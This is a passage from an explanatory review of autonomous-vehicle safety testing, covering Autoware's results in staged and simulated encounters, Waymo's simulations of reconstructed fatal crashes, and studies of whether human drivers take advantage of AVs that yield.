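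*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls for independent testers to assess AVs before companies deploy them widely, without needing access to the software's inner workings. It proposes two tests. The Behavioral Competency Test stages particular encounters, much like a driving test for people. The Driving Intelligence Test sends the AV on whole trips through simulated traffic to estimate its crash rate.

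The researchers base the competency test on recordings of real traffic, which show what encounters occur and how hard human drivers brake in them. The 11,701 cut-in examples come from Argoverse 2, a public collection of recorded traffic. For each starting position, the researchers calculate how hard the AV would have to brake to avoid a collision, and they grade the encounter by how few human drivers brake that hard. The table gives the grades for a vehicle that turns left across the AV's path.

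| Grade | Braking the AV needs | Human drivers who brake that hard (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| Trivial | up to 0.42 m/s² | more than 80% |
| Low risk | 0.42 to 2.31 m/s² | 10 to 80% |
| Medium risk | 2.31 to 4.24 m/s² | 1 to 10% |
| High risk | 4.24 to 7.06 m/s² | under 1% |
| Infeasible | over 7.06 m/s² | beyond the assumed limit on a dry road |

In turning scenarios, the grade also accounts for AVs that get clear by accelerating. The researchers drop trivial and infeasible cases and sample the high-risk range most densely, which leaves 783 cases in 14 scenarios. The AV runs each case three times and fails the scenario if it collides even once. The collision percentages therefore apply to deliberately difficult encounters and are much higher than the chance of a crash in an ordinary one.

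The crash rate is harder to measure because dangerous events are rare. At any moment, each simulated driver in the Driving Intelligence Test has a small chance of ignoring other vehicles, traffic lights or signs for a while, which leads to red-light running and failures to give way. If these chances were realistic, the AV would have to drive an enormous distance to meet enough violators. The researchers therefore use importance sampling, a statistical method that makes rare events more frequent and then corrects the results for the change. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, explains the procedure.

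1. At each moment, the simulator estimates how likely each nearby vehicle is to make a dangerous move, and how likely that move is to cause a crash with the AV.
2. It selects the vehicle for which the product of these two probabilities is highest. It multiplies the chance of the dangerous move by 3,000, up to a ceiling of 10% at intersections and 1% elsewhere. All the other vehicles behave normally.
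3. In the final calculation, each run counts in proportion to its weight, which is its probability in normal simulated traffic divided by its probability in the test.

Suppose a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a particular red light. The test raises this to 3%, so 100,000 approaches produce 3,000 violations instead of one. If the AV crashes in half of them, it has 1,500 crashes. The researchers weight each crash by 1/3,000 to correct for the raised violation rate, which gives 0.5 crashes per 100,000 approaches. Normal simulated traffic would give the same average, but the researchers would need thousands of times as many approaches to measure it.

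The method is unbiased only for the simulated traffic. The researchers adjusted the simulated drivers' error rates to fit five years of Michigan crash data, and the simulation then produced 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in the real data. This match confirms that the adjustment worked, but it is weaker evidence that simulated drivers run red lights as often as real ones, because a simulation with too many violations could give the same crash rate if too few of them ended in crashes.

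### How Autoware responded when it had priority

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II*, report that Autoware passed six of the 14 scenarios. In simulated traffic it crashed about once every 330 miles, roughly a thousand times as often as an average human driver. The true ratio is probably somewhat lower, because the simulation counts even slight contact as a crash, while state crash records miss many minor bumps. Perception errors do not explain the result, because the researchers bypassed the AV's sensors and gave the software every other road user's exact position.

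Under ordinary traffic rules, the other vehicle violates the AV's right-of-way in three of the scenarios, and the AV must give way in three others. Whether a cut-in is lawful depends on how much room the other driver leaves.

| What the other vehicle does | Who has priority | Runs | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turns left across the AV's path | AV | 297 | 165 (56%) |
| Enters a roundabout in front of the AV | AV | 222 | 102 (46%) |
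| Turns right into the AV's path | AV | 216 | 6 (3%) |
| Drives straight on while the AV turns right | Other vehicle | 111 | 36 (32%) |
| Circulates in a roundabout that the AV is entering | Other vehicle | 120 | 8 (7%) |
| Drives straight on while the AV turns left | Other vehicle | 273 | 7 (3%) |
| Cuts in from the next lane | Depends on the gap | 108 | 0 |

Overall, the AV collided in 37% of the runs in which another driver ignored its right of way and in 10% of those in which the rules required it to yield. The mix of cases differs between scenarios, so the exact ratio means little, but Autoware was clearly better at yielding when it was required to than when it was not.

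Autoware showed the same weakness in simulated trips. It did not slow down when it was in a roundabout and another vehicle approached the entrance with no sign of stopping. It reacted only when the vehicle was in its path, and it crashed repeatedly. Liu and colleagues find it understandable that an AV with priority keeps going, but think the AV should be more careful when the other driver clearly does not intend to stop.

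In the staged roundabout encounters, the AV usually braked soon enough but far too weakly. It started braking within 1.5 seconds in 82 of the 102 collisions, but its average deceleration was 0.5 m/s² or less in 96 of the 102. From its normal speed of 16 km/h, it would need almost 20 metres to stop at 0.5 m/s², compared with just over 3 metres at 3 m/s².

The AV responded even less to vehicles turning left. In 102 of the 165 collisions, it was between 9 and 19 metres from the conflict zone and travelling at 18 km/h when the other vehicle began to turn. It could have stopped in less than 7 metres by braking at 3 m/s² after a half-second delay. But it did not brake in 23 of these runs, and in the other 79 it typically waited 2.3 seconds and then hardly slowed. In the remaining 63 collisions, the other vehicle turned when the AV was already at the edge of the conflict zone, and braking could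 not have helped. The AV avoided a collision only when it was already slowing or stationary at the start of the turn.

Six of the 216 runs with right-turning vehicles ended in a collision, and the AV did not brake in any of those six. Another 58 runs came close, with the two vehicles passing through the same spot within a second of each other.

### Too bold in some encounters and too timid in others

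In cut-in tests, Autoware never collided, but its response was "ultra-conservative", the most cautious of five categories, in 79% of runs. It usually began braking at once and slowed at an average of about 2 m/s², regardless of how much braking was necessary, which ranged from 0.1 to 4.9 m/s². This was excessive for most cut-ins and too weak for the most dangerous one, in which the AV narrowly avoided a collision. When following another vehicle at steady speed, Autoware typically stayed 8.5 seconds behind, about six times the average gap that human drivers keep on highways.

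The AV also responded inconsistently to traffic lights. On one simulated trip, it was turning left on green when it stopped in the intersection, blocking the traffic behind. It was giving way to a car on the cross street that faced a red light. The AV's software predicted that the car would drive straight through, because its predictions of other vehicles' movements did not account for traffic lights. In a test-track encounter, a simulated car did run a red light. The AV had a green light and slowed down, but not enough to avoid a collision.

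The software treated a law-abiding driver at the traffic light as if they might break the rules, but treated a violator at the roundabout as if they were law-abiding until it was too late. Set-based prediction would handle both cases more consistently because it assumes that each driver obeys a rule until there is evidence otherwise. Making Autoware more cautious everywhere would reduce the roundabout crashes but cause more needless stops on green. A developer would do better to improve how it recognizes violators and let it brake harder when it detects one.

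An AV can even drive too aggressively and too cautiously in the same encounter. In six of the roundabout collisions, it entered the conflict zone ahead of the other vehicle, then braked to about 2 km/h just past the crossing point, and the other vehicle hit it from behind. Either giving way earlier or continuing without braking would probably have prevented these crashes.

In another roundabout, a car intruded slightly into the AV's path. The AV changed its route to keep clear and then got stuck because of a software error, which Autoware's developers later fixed. The researchers exclude trips on which the AV gets stuck, so the crash rate does not reflect such failures.

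Autoware's results also depend on how the researchers construct the encounters. Autoware failed 14 of 46 cut-in cases in the 2025 version of the study and none of 36 in the 2026 version. With right-turning vehicles, it failed 39 of 72 cases in 2025 and three of 72 in 2026. Its overall score was six out of 14 both times, though two of the six scenarios it passed were different. The two versions report the same crash rate and number of simulated trips, so those figures probably come from the same runs.

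These failures show what can go wrong, but Autoware does not represent commercial systems. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports that Waymo's crash rate is 68% below that of human drivers.

### Waymo's software in reconstructed fatal crashes

In *Waymo Simulated Driving Behavior in Reconstructed Fatal Crashes*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2021) at Waymo studied fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, where the company later ran a robotaxi service. An outside engineering firm, which did not know who would use the results, used police reports, photographs and other records to reconstruct 91 of the 107 fatal crashes recorded there between 2008 and 2017. The researchers then replaced one driver at a time with Waymo's software in simulation. They excluded some vehicles, including those on roads with speed limits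 above 45 mph. This left 72 crashes, in which they could replace 52 drivers who initiated a crash and 39 who responded to the initiator.

The software drove to the scene in its own way and at its own speed, and the researchers timed its arrival to coincide with the other road user's. They also simulated sensor errors and fairly long computing delays.

Waymo's *Replaying real life* (2021) reports that when the software replaced the driver who initiated each crash, it avoided all 52 crashes without needing to brake or steer hard. It did so by giving way, choosing suitable gaps and obeying traffic signals. Replacing the drivers who cause such crashes with AVs would save many lives. But the software only had to refrain from doing what the original driver did, so the result doesn't show how it handles someone else's violation.

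As the responder, the autonomous vehicle avoided 32 of 39 crashes (82%) and made another four less severe. In the other three, a vehicle struck it from behind, and nothing it did made a difference. When witnesses disagreed about who had run a red light, the researchers assumed the other driver had, so these crashes count among the responder tests.

The software avoided 32 crashes as a responder. In 20 of them, mild action was enough, such as slowing down when an oncoming car starts to edge out for a left turn. This is priority reassignment, and it worked because the software detected the problem early. The other 12 required emergency braking or swerving.

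All 39 responder tests came from crashes, so they favour caution. An AV that stopped for every car on a side street would do very well, because the tests include no drivers who were about to give way. The reconstructions also leave out most of the surrounding traffic, so an AV that braked hard could seldom be hit from behind, a risk that Qi's analysis of an AV caught between two human drivers includes.

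### Comparison with an attentive driver

The drivers in the original crashes are a poor standard for judging how a vehicle responds to a violation. Police reported that many people involved in the Chandler crashes were impaired, and others may have been tired or distracted. Scanlon and colleagues therefore modeled a sober driver who is always looking at the danger, though no real person drives like this all the time.

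The modelled driver initially expects the other road user to behave normally, and changes that expectation as evidence against it builds up. Its response time depends on when the first surprising sign appears and how quickly the situation becomes clear. The driver then brakes at up to 8.3 m/s², reaching that level in less than 0.3 seconds, and may also swerve. The researchers based these values on recordings of real crashes and near-crashes.

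They tested the model in the 16 conflicts where Waymo's software had needed emergency action.

| Result in 16 conflicts | Waymo's software | Attentive-driver model |
|---|---|---|
| Crash avoided | 12 | 10 |
| Crash made less severe | 4 | 5 |
| Crash not made less severe | 0 | 1 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

The software's advantage in crashes avoided comes from only two cases. If it and the modelled driver were equally good, there would be a one in four chance of both cases favouring the software. The injury figures are stronger evidence, because the software had the lower injury risk in all six conflicts where it, the modelled driver or both crashed. In three of those six, the modelled driver had not begun to brake or steer before the impact, and Scanlon and colleagues attribute the software's advantage mainly to its faster response.

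All the remaining crashes involved someone turning left across the AV's path. Autoware also had the most trouble with this manoeuvre when other vehicles took its priority. A driver waiting to turn left can stand still like a law-abiding driver, then cut across with a second or two to spare.

The comparison covers only the last moments before a crash. The model copies the software's driving, including its speed and any early slowing, until emergency action becomes necessary, and only then responds on its own. The comparison therefore cannot show whether an attentive person would have seen the danger sooner and avoided the emergency. In one case, the model did worse than the original driver, who had been travelling just below the speed limit. The model had copied the speed of Waymo's software, which was exactly at the limit, and did not slow down before the impact.

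Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2026) presented the comparison again at an automotive engineering congress in April, with the same 16 conflicts and no new results. The software results date from 2021, so they are a poor guide to how Waymo's current cars would perform.

### Who chooses the tests

Waymo chose the location, ran the simulations on its own platform and designed the benchmark model. It limited its opportunities to select favourable cases by including every suitable fatal crash in the area and hiring an outside firm to reconstruct them. Even so, outsiders cannot rerun the study without the software. Liu and colleagues point out in *Part I* that the public has little access to the details of AV companies' test procedures, so a company could publish only the tests its software passes.

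Independent testers can avoid this problem if they have a car and a track. The Michigan researchers tested a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving, which still required human supervision. A dummy car sat on a remote-controlled platform low enough for the Tesla to drive over in a collision. The dummy car turned left across the Tesla's path in five cases of varying difficulty, and a child-sized dummy stepped into the road in five more. The Tesla, travelling at about 20 mph, avoided a collision in all ten.

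Five successes are too few to establish that the software is reliable. Even if it crashed in 45% of such left-turn encounters, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through five without a collision. Showing that it crashes in fewer than 1% would take about 300 consecutive encounters without a collision.

### Violators that never react

In the Michigan competency test, the other vehicle's movements are fixed in advance. Liu and colleagues explain in the 2025 version that this vehicle keeps a constant speed and does not react to the AV, which makes the test easier to stage on a real track. In the Waymo reconstructions, the other road user's movements come from the original crash. The violators in Michigan's simulated traffic are inattentive, so they are unlikely to respond to the AV.

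A real violator may brake or swerve at the last moment, so these tests may overstate the number of crashes. But a late reaction can also make a crash more likely, for instance if the violator stops in the AV's escape path.

Violators whose behavior is fixed also make it impossible to judge an AV that asserts its priority. Suppose eight out of ten drivers who edge out of a side street would stop if the AV held its speed. On the road, an AV that held its speed would usually get through without delay, though it would have to be able to brake in time for the other two. Against a dummy that never stops, holding its speed would fail every time unless it could get through first, and the safest policy would always be to give way early. Developers who tuned their software to such tests would make the AV more yielding, and the results would not show the added delay to traffic, because the Michigan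 researchers leave traffic flow out of their assessment and Waymo's reconstructions contain hardly any other traffic.

Nor can simulated violators learn over many encounters that an AV always brakes, as commuters who pass the same robotaxis every day can.

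## Whether human drivers take advantage of vehicles that yield

If robotaxis always brake, simple economics predicts that people who meet them often will start pulling out in front of them. Researchers have looked for this effect in driving simulators, on public roads and in laboratory games. Several studies found it, a freeway study found no clear difference, and in one simulator experiment drivers hesitated more in front of AVs than in front of human drivers.

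### The cost of going first

A driver waiting on a side road and a car approaching on the main road are in the situation that game theorists call chicken. Each would rather go first, but if neither gives way they crash, which is worse for both than waiting. The driver on the side road gains by going if

*p* × *C* < *V*

where *p* is the chance of a crash, *C* is what a crash would cost that driver and *V* is the value of the time saved.

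Suppose a driver at a junction saves five seconds by going first, worth 2.8 cents at $20 an hour, and a crash would cost the driver $20,000. Going first is worthwhile only if the chance of a crash is below about 1 in 720,000. If human drivers on the main road fail to brake once in 10,000 times, the expected cost of going first is $2, far more than the gain. If an AV fails to brake once in ten million times, the expected cost is 0.2 cents, which is less than the gain. Drivers don't do this calculation at a junction, and courtesy and fear of the police also hold them back, but the difference in risk explains why they could treat a vehicle worse if it yields more reliably.

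*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) argues that pedestrians will take advantage of cars that yield. In its first game, a pedestrian at a crosswalk waits for a human driver. In the second, the pedestrian crosses in front of a self-driving car, knowing that it "will not be drunk or distracted", as Millard-Ball puts it in UC Santa Cruz's *Driving Change*. *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (Millard-Ball, 2016) imagines Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050, when self-driving cars are the norm. He thinks that being held up in city traffic may slow the adoption of AVs, UC Santa Cruz reports. The argument depends on people being able to tell which cars drive themselves. People who are unsure may wait until they know that the car has seen them, as The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self Driving Cars Into Traffic Jam Hell* notes.

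The theory alone is not enough to predict how drivers will behave, because they differ from pedestrians in ways that could make them more or less likely to take advantage of an AV that yields. A car's steel body and airbags make a collision at city speed less likely to kill the driver, which lowers *C*. But a driver who pulls out in front of an AV is breaking the law in a car that can be identified by its number plate, whereas a pedestrian on a crosswalk often has priority.

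### Drivers in simulators

In *An investigation into human-autonomous vs. human-human vehicle interaction in time-critical situations* (2019), Trende, Unni and colleagues had people in a driving simulator decide whether to merge in front of human-driven vehicles or AVs. Under time pressure, participants accepted significantly more gaps in front of AVs. The two kinds of vehicle drove alike, but the experimenters had told participants that AVs would drive so as to avoid collisions. The difference therefore came from what people believed about AVs, as the theory predicts.

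The effect may come mainly from people who already drive aggressively. Ma and Zhang, in *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic* (2022), showed 36 drivers videos of traffic encounters and asked what they would do. The 12 with an aggressive driving style were more likely to take advantage of an AV than of a human driver, while the 12 defensive drivers made no such distinction. The study recorded only stated intentions from a small group, and the videos had first shown the AVs hesitating, for example by waiting three seconds after a light turned green.

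Reddy, Raju and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment at Delft University of Technology and got a different result, reported in *Incorporating Behavioral Adaptation of Human Drivers in Predicting Traffic Efficiency*. They put 114 people in a simulator and analysed the driving of 95. Each participant drove along a motorway and a regional road, then stopped at three T-junctions and waited for a gap in the traffic on the main road. In three of each participant's four drives, half the vehicles were AVs. In some drives the AVs were yellow and the participants knew what the colour meant, and in others they looked like ordinary cars.

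"Less defensive" AVs aimed to stay 1.5 seconds behind the vehicle ahead and "more defensive" AVs 3.5 seconds, while human-driven vehicles kept between 0.5 and 1.5 seconds. Participants could learn these driving styles only on the roads before the junctions. At the junctions, the researchers drew all the gaps from the same range of 3 to 10 seconds, so that differences in gap size could not explain differences in participants' behaviour.

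Reddy and colleagues then fitted a formula for the chance that a driver accepts a gap. The table shows this chance, calculated from their published coefficients, for a driver with an anxious driving style on the first drive in traffic with recognisable, less defensive AVs.

| Gap | Chance of going in front of an AV | Chance of going in front of a human-driven car |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 3% | 9% |
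| 5 s | 7% | 13% |
| 6 s | 14% | 19% |
| 7 s | 28% | 27% |
| 8 s | 48% | 37% |

Drivers were less willing to take short gaps in front of these AVs than in front of human-driven cars, which is the opposite of exploitation. For gaps longer than about 7 seconds, the formula predicts that they are more willing to go in front of the AV. The evidence for both differences is modest, since the coefficients that distinguish AVs from human-driven cars are significant only at the 10% level.

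The results for more defensive AVs tentatively suggest that human drivers exploit them. *Human Driving Behavior when Interacting with Automated Vehicles* (Reddy, 2025), a doctoral dissertation that draws on the same experiment, reports that drivers accepted smaller gaps when recognisable AVs drove more defensively. When drivers could not recognise the AVs, they tended to copy the style of the traffic around them and accepted larger gaps among defensive vehicles. However, the best-fitting formula for traffic with more defensive AVs used only gap size, so any effect of recognising the AVs was too weak to improve the prediction.

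### Why the delay on the side road rose

Reddy and colleagues put these formulas into the traffic simulator SUMO. Each hour, 600 vehicles passed along the main road and 200 human-driven vehicles tried to join from the side road. With only human drivers, the median delay on the side road was about 39 seconds. When less defensive AVs made up 75% of the main-road traffic, the delay rose to about 95 seconds, even if drivers on the side road accepted gaps as they do in ordinary traffic. If those drivers instead recognised the AVs and behaved as they had in the driving simulator, the delay reached 167 seconds.

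The rise from 39 to 95 seconds comes from traffic spacing. Human drivers bunch up and leave long openings between the bunches, while AVs with larger following distances fill those openings. Suppose two gaps add up to 12 seconds. The formula for ordinary traffic gives an anxious driver on the first drive an 81% chance of pulling out in one of them if they last 1 and 11 seconds, but a 30% chance if both last 6 seconds.

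The further rise to 167 seconds comes from drivers' reluctance to take short gaps in front of recognisable AVs. Because the side road was already congested, each refused gap also delayed everyone in the queue. Reddy and colleagues say earlier models underestimate this delay by up to 75%. Including drivers' adaptation raises the estimate by 75%, from 95 to 167 seconds, which means the estimate without it is 43% too low, not 75%.

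Drivers' reluctance to pull out in front of the AVs slightly reduced the AVs' own delays. At a penetration rate of 25%, less defensive AVs were delayed 0.8 seconds less on the main road when drivers could recognise them. Human-driven cars on the main road lost more time, up to 0.8 seconds each at a penetration rate of 75%, probably because drivers on the side road pulled out in front of them instead. An operator that measured only its own fleet's delay would miss both this added delay and the far larger delay on the side road.

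Real drivers would be unlikely to wait almost three minutes as patiently as the simulated ones. The formulas do not account for impatience because participants in the driving simulator never waited long. Longer waits might lead people to accept smaller gaps, in which case cautious traffic would cause the priority violations it had seemed to prevent.

### Tests on real roads

Soni and colleagues (2022) tested gap acceptance with real cars in the Netherlands. They used the Wizard of Oz method, in which a person drives a car that appears to drive itself. Participants indicated the last moment when they would consider it safe to merge in front of the approaching car. They accepted significantly smaller gaps when the car looked like an AV. Reddy, who worked on the test, adds that after overtaking the apparent AV, participants also moved back in closer to it, and closer still after the researchers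 gave them favourable information about AVs.

The overtaking result is stronger because participants carried out that manoeuvre, whereas at the junction they only indicated their judgement. The effect of information also matters for operators, because a company that advertises how reliably its cars avoid collisions may be teaching other drivers to cut in front of them.

In *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, a study for NHTSA, Jenness, Benedick and colleagues (2026) observed drivers who did not know they were in an experiment. The researchers drove a Cadillac on freeways in Maryland, sometimes looking normal and sometimes fitted with large "self-driving" signs, a pod on the roof and an illuminated panel that read "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". They counted a cut-in when a vehicle entered the lane less than 0.6 seconds ahead of the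 Cadillac, and tailgating when one stayed less than one second behind it for at least 20 seconds.

| | Normal appearance | Marked as self-driving |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles entering the lane ahead | 431 | 869 |
| Of these, cut-ins | 51 (11.8%) | 117 (13.5%) |
| Vehicles following | 675 | 1,448 |
| Of these, tailgating | 75 (11.1%) | 177 (12.2%) |

Neither difference is statistically significant. About 27 vehicles per trip changed lanes in front of the car, with or without the signs. But the sample is too small to rule out a moderate effect. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in the cut-in rate with the signs runs from a decrease of 2 percentage points to an increase of 5. If one driver in ten exploited AVs and cut in twice as often in front of them, the overall rate would rise from 11.8% to 13.0%, which this study could not have detected.

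Jenness and colleagues found that drivers tailgated less when the panel read "Automation ON" (9.8%) than when it read "Automation OFF" (14.1%), the opposite of what we would expect if they were taking advantage of automation. The difference is statistically significant, but the researchers made many comparisons, and one in twenty would be significant by chance even if there were no real effect. Passing drivers were also about twice as likely to move a lane further away when the car carried the signs.

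The drives took place in 2019, when hardly anyone in Maryland had seen an AV. About 30% of passing drivers stared at the marked car for more than two seconds, compared with 3% for the unmarked one, and some people took photographs, because the marked car was a novelty. Most of these drivers had had no chance to learn that AVs yield, and they could also see a person in the driver's seat.

### Recorded encounters with real AVs

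Companies have published recordings made by AVs in ordinary traffic, in cities where at least some people had encountered them before. *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections* (Rahmani, Xu and colleagues, 2024) used recordings from Waymo and Lyft's former self-driving programme to study about 2,600 encounters at intersections where every approach has a stop sign.

Rahmani and colleagues asked which vehicle would have reached the point where their paths cross first if both had kept their speed. Suppose an AV is 10 metres from that point and a human-driven car is 15 metres away, both moving at 5 m/s. The AV would arrive after two seconds and the car after three. If the car goes first anyway, its driver may have sped up to get ahead. They found this more often with Lyft's AVs than with Waymo's, and suggest that Lyft's more cautious driving encouraged it. After a human-driven car had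 crossed, Lyft's AVs took 7.4 seconds on average to reach the same point, and Waymo's took 5.3. Human drivers in the two sets of recordings took 4.7 and 4.1 seconds on average.

The pattern also has a more innocent explanation. The AV in the example could have slowed from 5 to 2 m/s, delaying its arrival to five seconds, so that the other driver could go first without speeding up. Both vehicles would then lose less time than if they had waited for each other. The braking data show little sign of bullying. To avoid a car that crossed first, Lyft's AVs needed to brake at up to 0.65 m/s² on average, compared with 0.61 m/s² for human drivers in the same recordings. Both rates are gentler than the deceleration from lifting off the accelerator in many cars. The companies also recorded in different cities, so local driving habits may explain part of the difference between their results.

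In *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026) searched Waymo's recordings for drivers who changed lanes closely ahead of another vehicle. They found 706 cut-ins in front of Waymo cars and 3,172 in front of human-driven vehicles nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of Waymo cars and 9.57 metres in front of human-driven vehicles. The difference was similar when they compared only vehicles travelling at 40 to 65 km/h.

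Alhuraish and colleagues regard this as evidence that drivers either exploit AVs or have learned to trust their braking. However, only 9.1% of cut-ins in front of the AV left less than 5 metres, compared with 14.4% in front of human-driven vehicles. Drivers seem to have left moderately short gaps more often with the AV, but dangerously short ones less often.

The speed data make the results even harder to interpret because the paper describes them inconsistently. It defines relative speed as the speed of the car cutting in minus that of the vehicle behind it, and gives a median of 6.9 km/h for the AV and 3.8 km/h for human-driven vehicles. By this definition, the car cutting in was usually faster, so the gap was opening. Elsewhere, the paper describes the same figures as a higher closing speed, and it also says the AV's speed was equal to or above the other car's in 91% of cases. The first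 description fits the data best, because time-to-collision can be calculated only when the gap is closing, and the researchers could calculate it for only 61 of the 706 cut-ins.

If the gaps were widening, the difference between them nearly disappears within two seconds. At the median speeds, a gap of 7.58 metres in front of the AV grows to 11.4 metres in that time, and a gap of 9.57 metres in front of a human driver grows to 11.7. A driver who is moving faster than the vehicle behind can safely enter a shorter gap, whether that vehicle is an AV or has a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues matched the vehicles' own speeds, but they would also have to match the relative speeds to remove this effect.

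The reported distances are also inconsistent. The median smallest distance during the lane change is 12.1 metres for the AV, larger than the median gap at entry. This is impossible if both are measured from bumper to bumper, as the paper defines them. Perhaps one measurement includes the length of a car. Until someone resolves these contradictions, the study is weak evidence that drivers exploit AVs, and its proposal to add at least 2 metres to AVs' safety margins is premature.

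### Games with money at stake

In *Emergence and collapse of reciprocity in semiautomatic driving coordination experiments with humans*, Shirado, Kasahara and Christakis (2023) had 300 people play chicken in pairs with small robotic cars that they controlled over the internet. The cars started at opposite ends of a single-lane road. A player could give way by leaving the road, which cut the car's speed by 75%. Each pair played ten rounds, and players earned up to $1.50 a round, with more for reaching the other end sooner.

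Some pairs drove without assistance. Others had cars that braked automatically before an obstacle, or cars that steered off the road at the last moment to avoid a head-on crash. Half the pairs could send each other two messages, "Go ahead." and "Thank you!"

| Assistance in both cars | One player gave way (no messages) | Players took turns (no messages) | Players took turns (with messages) |
|---|---|---|---|
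| None | 35% of rounds | 5% | 25% |
| Automatic braking | 49% | 7% | 32% |
| Automatic steering | 5% | 0% | 0% |

Automatic steering reduced the penalty for refusing to give way. Suppose an undisturbed run is worth 10 points, a player who gives way by leaving the road loses 3, and a player whose car swerves automatically loses 2. If both players drive straight, both cars swerve and each player gets 8. A player who gives way gets only 7, so driving straight is better whatever the other player does. Taking turns would earn each player 8.5 on average, but neither has a reason to start. Shirado and colleagues found that cooperation remained impaired even after they switched the automatic steering off.

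This supports the prediction that people stop giving way once they lose nothing by refusing. Both players were human, though, and both had the same protection, so the experiment does not show how people treat a machine. Karpus and colleagues (2021) studied this in experiments on "algorithm exploitation", in which people played economic games, including chicken, with either a person or an AI. Participants expected the AI to cooperate about as much as a person would, but they returned its cooperation less. In these games people exploited the AI even though they trusted it, so making AVs more trustworthy would not by itself make people treat them better.

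### Why the findings disagree

The road and simulator studies differ in what people knew about the AVs and in what they stood to lose by misjudging them.

| Study | What people knew about the AVs | What they risked | How they treated AVs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trende and colleagues | The experimenters had said that AVs avoid collisions | Nothing physical | Accepted more gaps when hurried |
| Reddy and colleagues, less defensive AVs | Their colour, and how they had driven earlier in the trip | Nothing physical | Accepted fewer short gaps |
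| Soni and colleagues | Their appearance, and for some people favourable information | Little at the junction, more when overtaking | Accepted smaller gaps |
| Jenness and colleagues | A sign on one unfamiliar car | A freeway crash | No clear difference in cut-ins or tailgating |
| Rahmani and colleagues | Visible sensors, perhaps local experience | A crash at low speed | Went ahead of Lyft's AVs more often than Waymo's |
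| Alhuraish and colleagues | Visible sensors, perhaps local experience | A crash at city or highway speed | Left shorter gaps, but fewer under 5 metres |

People's beliefs explain more of the disagreement than the type of study does. Drivers took smaller gaps after hearing that AVs were safe or would avoid a crash, but held back when they had only seen AVs follow other cars fairly closely. The best evidence comes from Soni and colleagues, who changed the information drivers received but kept the car and the road the same. Similarly, in a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues (2020), summarised by Rahmani and colleagues, only drivers who believed in the technology followed an AV more closely than they followed a human driver.

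Familiarity should therefore matter a great deal, but none of these studies followed the same drivers over months of encounters with AVs. Reddy and colleagues expect that drivers who get used to defensive AVs may become more aggressive towards them. Drivers may instead become less aggressive towards AVs that don't readily give way. A simulator session of about an hour is too short to show either change.

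Nearly all the road and simulator evidence also concerns gaps, and a driver who takes a smaller gap has not necessarily broken a rule. Taking the gap violates priority only if the AV has to brake or swerve. Waymo's cars typically slowed only slightly after a cut-in, losing a median of 2.4 km/h in the first two seconds, compared with 1.4 km/h for human-driven vehicles. No experiment here tested whether people run red lights or ignore give-way signs more readily because the approaching car is an AV. Drivers who squeeze into a gap have usually looked at the other car and judged whether they can fit, while many red-light runners have not looked at all.

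### Assertive driving as a deterrent

If some drivers exploit AVs that always yield, an AV could try to discourage them by asserting its right of way. Reddy and colleagues' experiment supports this idea, since drivers pulled out less often in front of recognisable AVs that had followed other cars more closely. The comparison between Lyft and Waymo also supports it, and Waymo's cars have since become even more assertive.

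A serious theoretical objection to assertive driving is that it deters only people who believe the AV might not brake, and that belief is false if the AV always brakes in the end. The threat is credible from human drivers because they are sometimes distracted, angry or slow, but not from an AV with good brakes and quick reactions. A driver who tests one AV and sees it brake knows how the whole fleet behaves, and a video of the encounter can teach thousands of others.

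To make the threat of a collision real, an operator would have to accept some crashes that its AVs could have avoided. By the earlier calculation, a crash in about one of every 720,000 encounters would deter a perfectly rational driver. But real people cannot perceive a risk that small, so deterring them would take many more crashes. No responsible operator could choose this policy, because it would cause avoidable crashes and breach the duty to avoid a collision that RSS and the law both impose on a driver with priority.

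Bluffing can still work for a while, but it leaves the AV less distance to stop. At 50 km/h, an AV that relies on emergency braking can hold its speed 1.2 seconds longer than one that brakes firmly, but it then has no margin for a wet road or a late detection.

Suppose a cautious AV that brakes early hits one in 1,000 violators, and an assertive one that brakes at the last moment hits one in 100. The assertive AV would have to deter 90% of violators to have no more crashes than the cautious one. If 20% of violators never saw the AV, the assertive one would have twice as many crashes even if it deterred everyone else. These rates are invented, but the problem is general. An assertive AV can deter only drivers who are paying attention, and it gives up braking distance that matters most when the other driver isn't.

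At walking pace, the trade-off almost disappears. An AV edging into an intersection at 5 km/h, with a response time of half a second and braking at 3 m/s², stops in about a metre, so it can show that it intends to go and still give way if the other driver keeps coming. The comparison between Lyft and Waymo comes from all-way stops, where low speeds are normal, so it supports edging forward there much more strongly than it supports holding speed on a main road. Shirado and colleagues' result with automatic braking is consistent with this. When the cars stopped short of each other, the players had time to work out who should go and gave way more often.

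Besides the risk of a crash, drivers can face penalties. If the fine were $200, a rational driver who saves 2.8 cents' worth of time by taking priority would stop doing so if the chance of being fined exceeded about 1 in 7,200. AVs already carry cameras that could record the violation, but using them for enforcement would require legal authority and make every robotaxi a surveillance vehicle. Enforcement is simpler at a mine, where the manager knows who was driving each truck and can take repeat offenders off the haul road.

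## Keeping to the speed limit among drivers who exceed it

An AV has to judge a speeding car correctly when their paths cross, and it has to choose its own speed when the traffic around it is over the limit. The first problem is mostly one of measurement, but the second is disputed, and the two leading robotaxi companies have settled it differently.

### Judging a speeding car at a crossing

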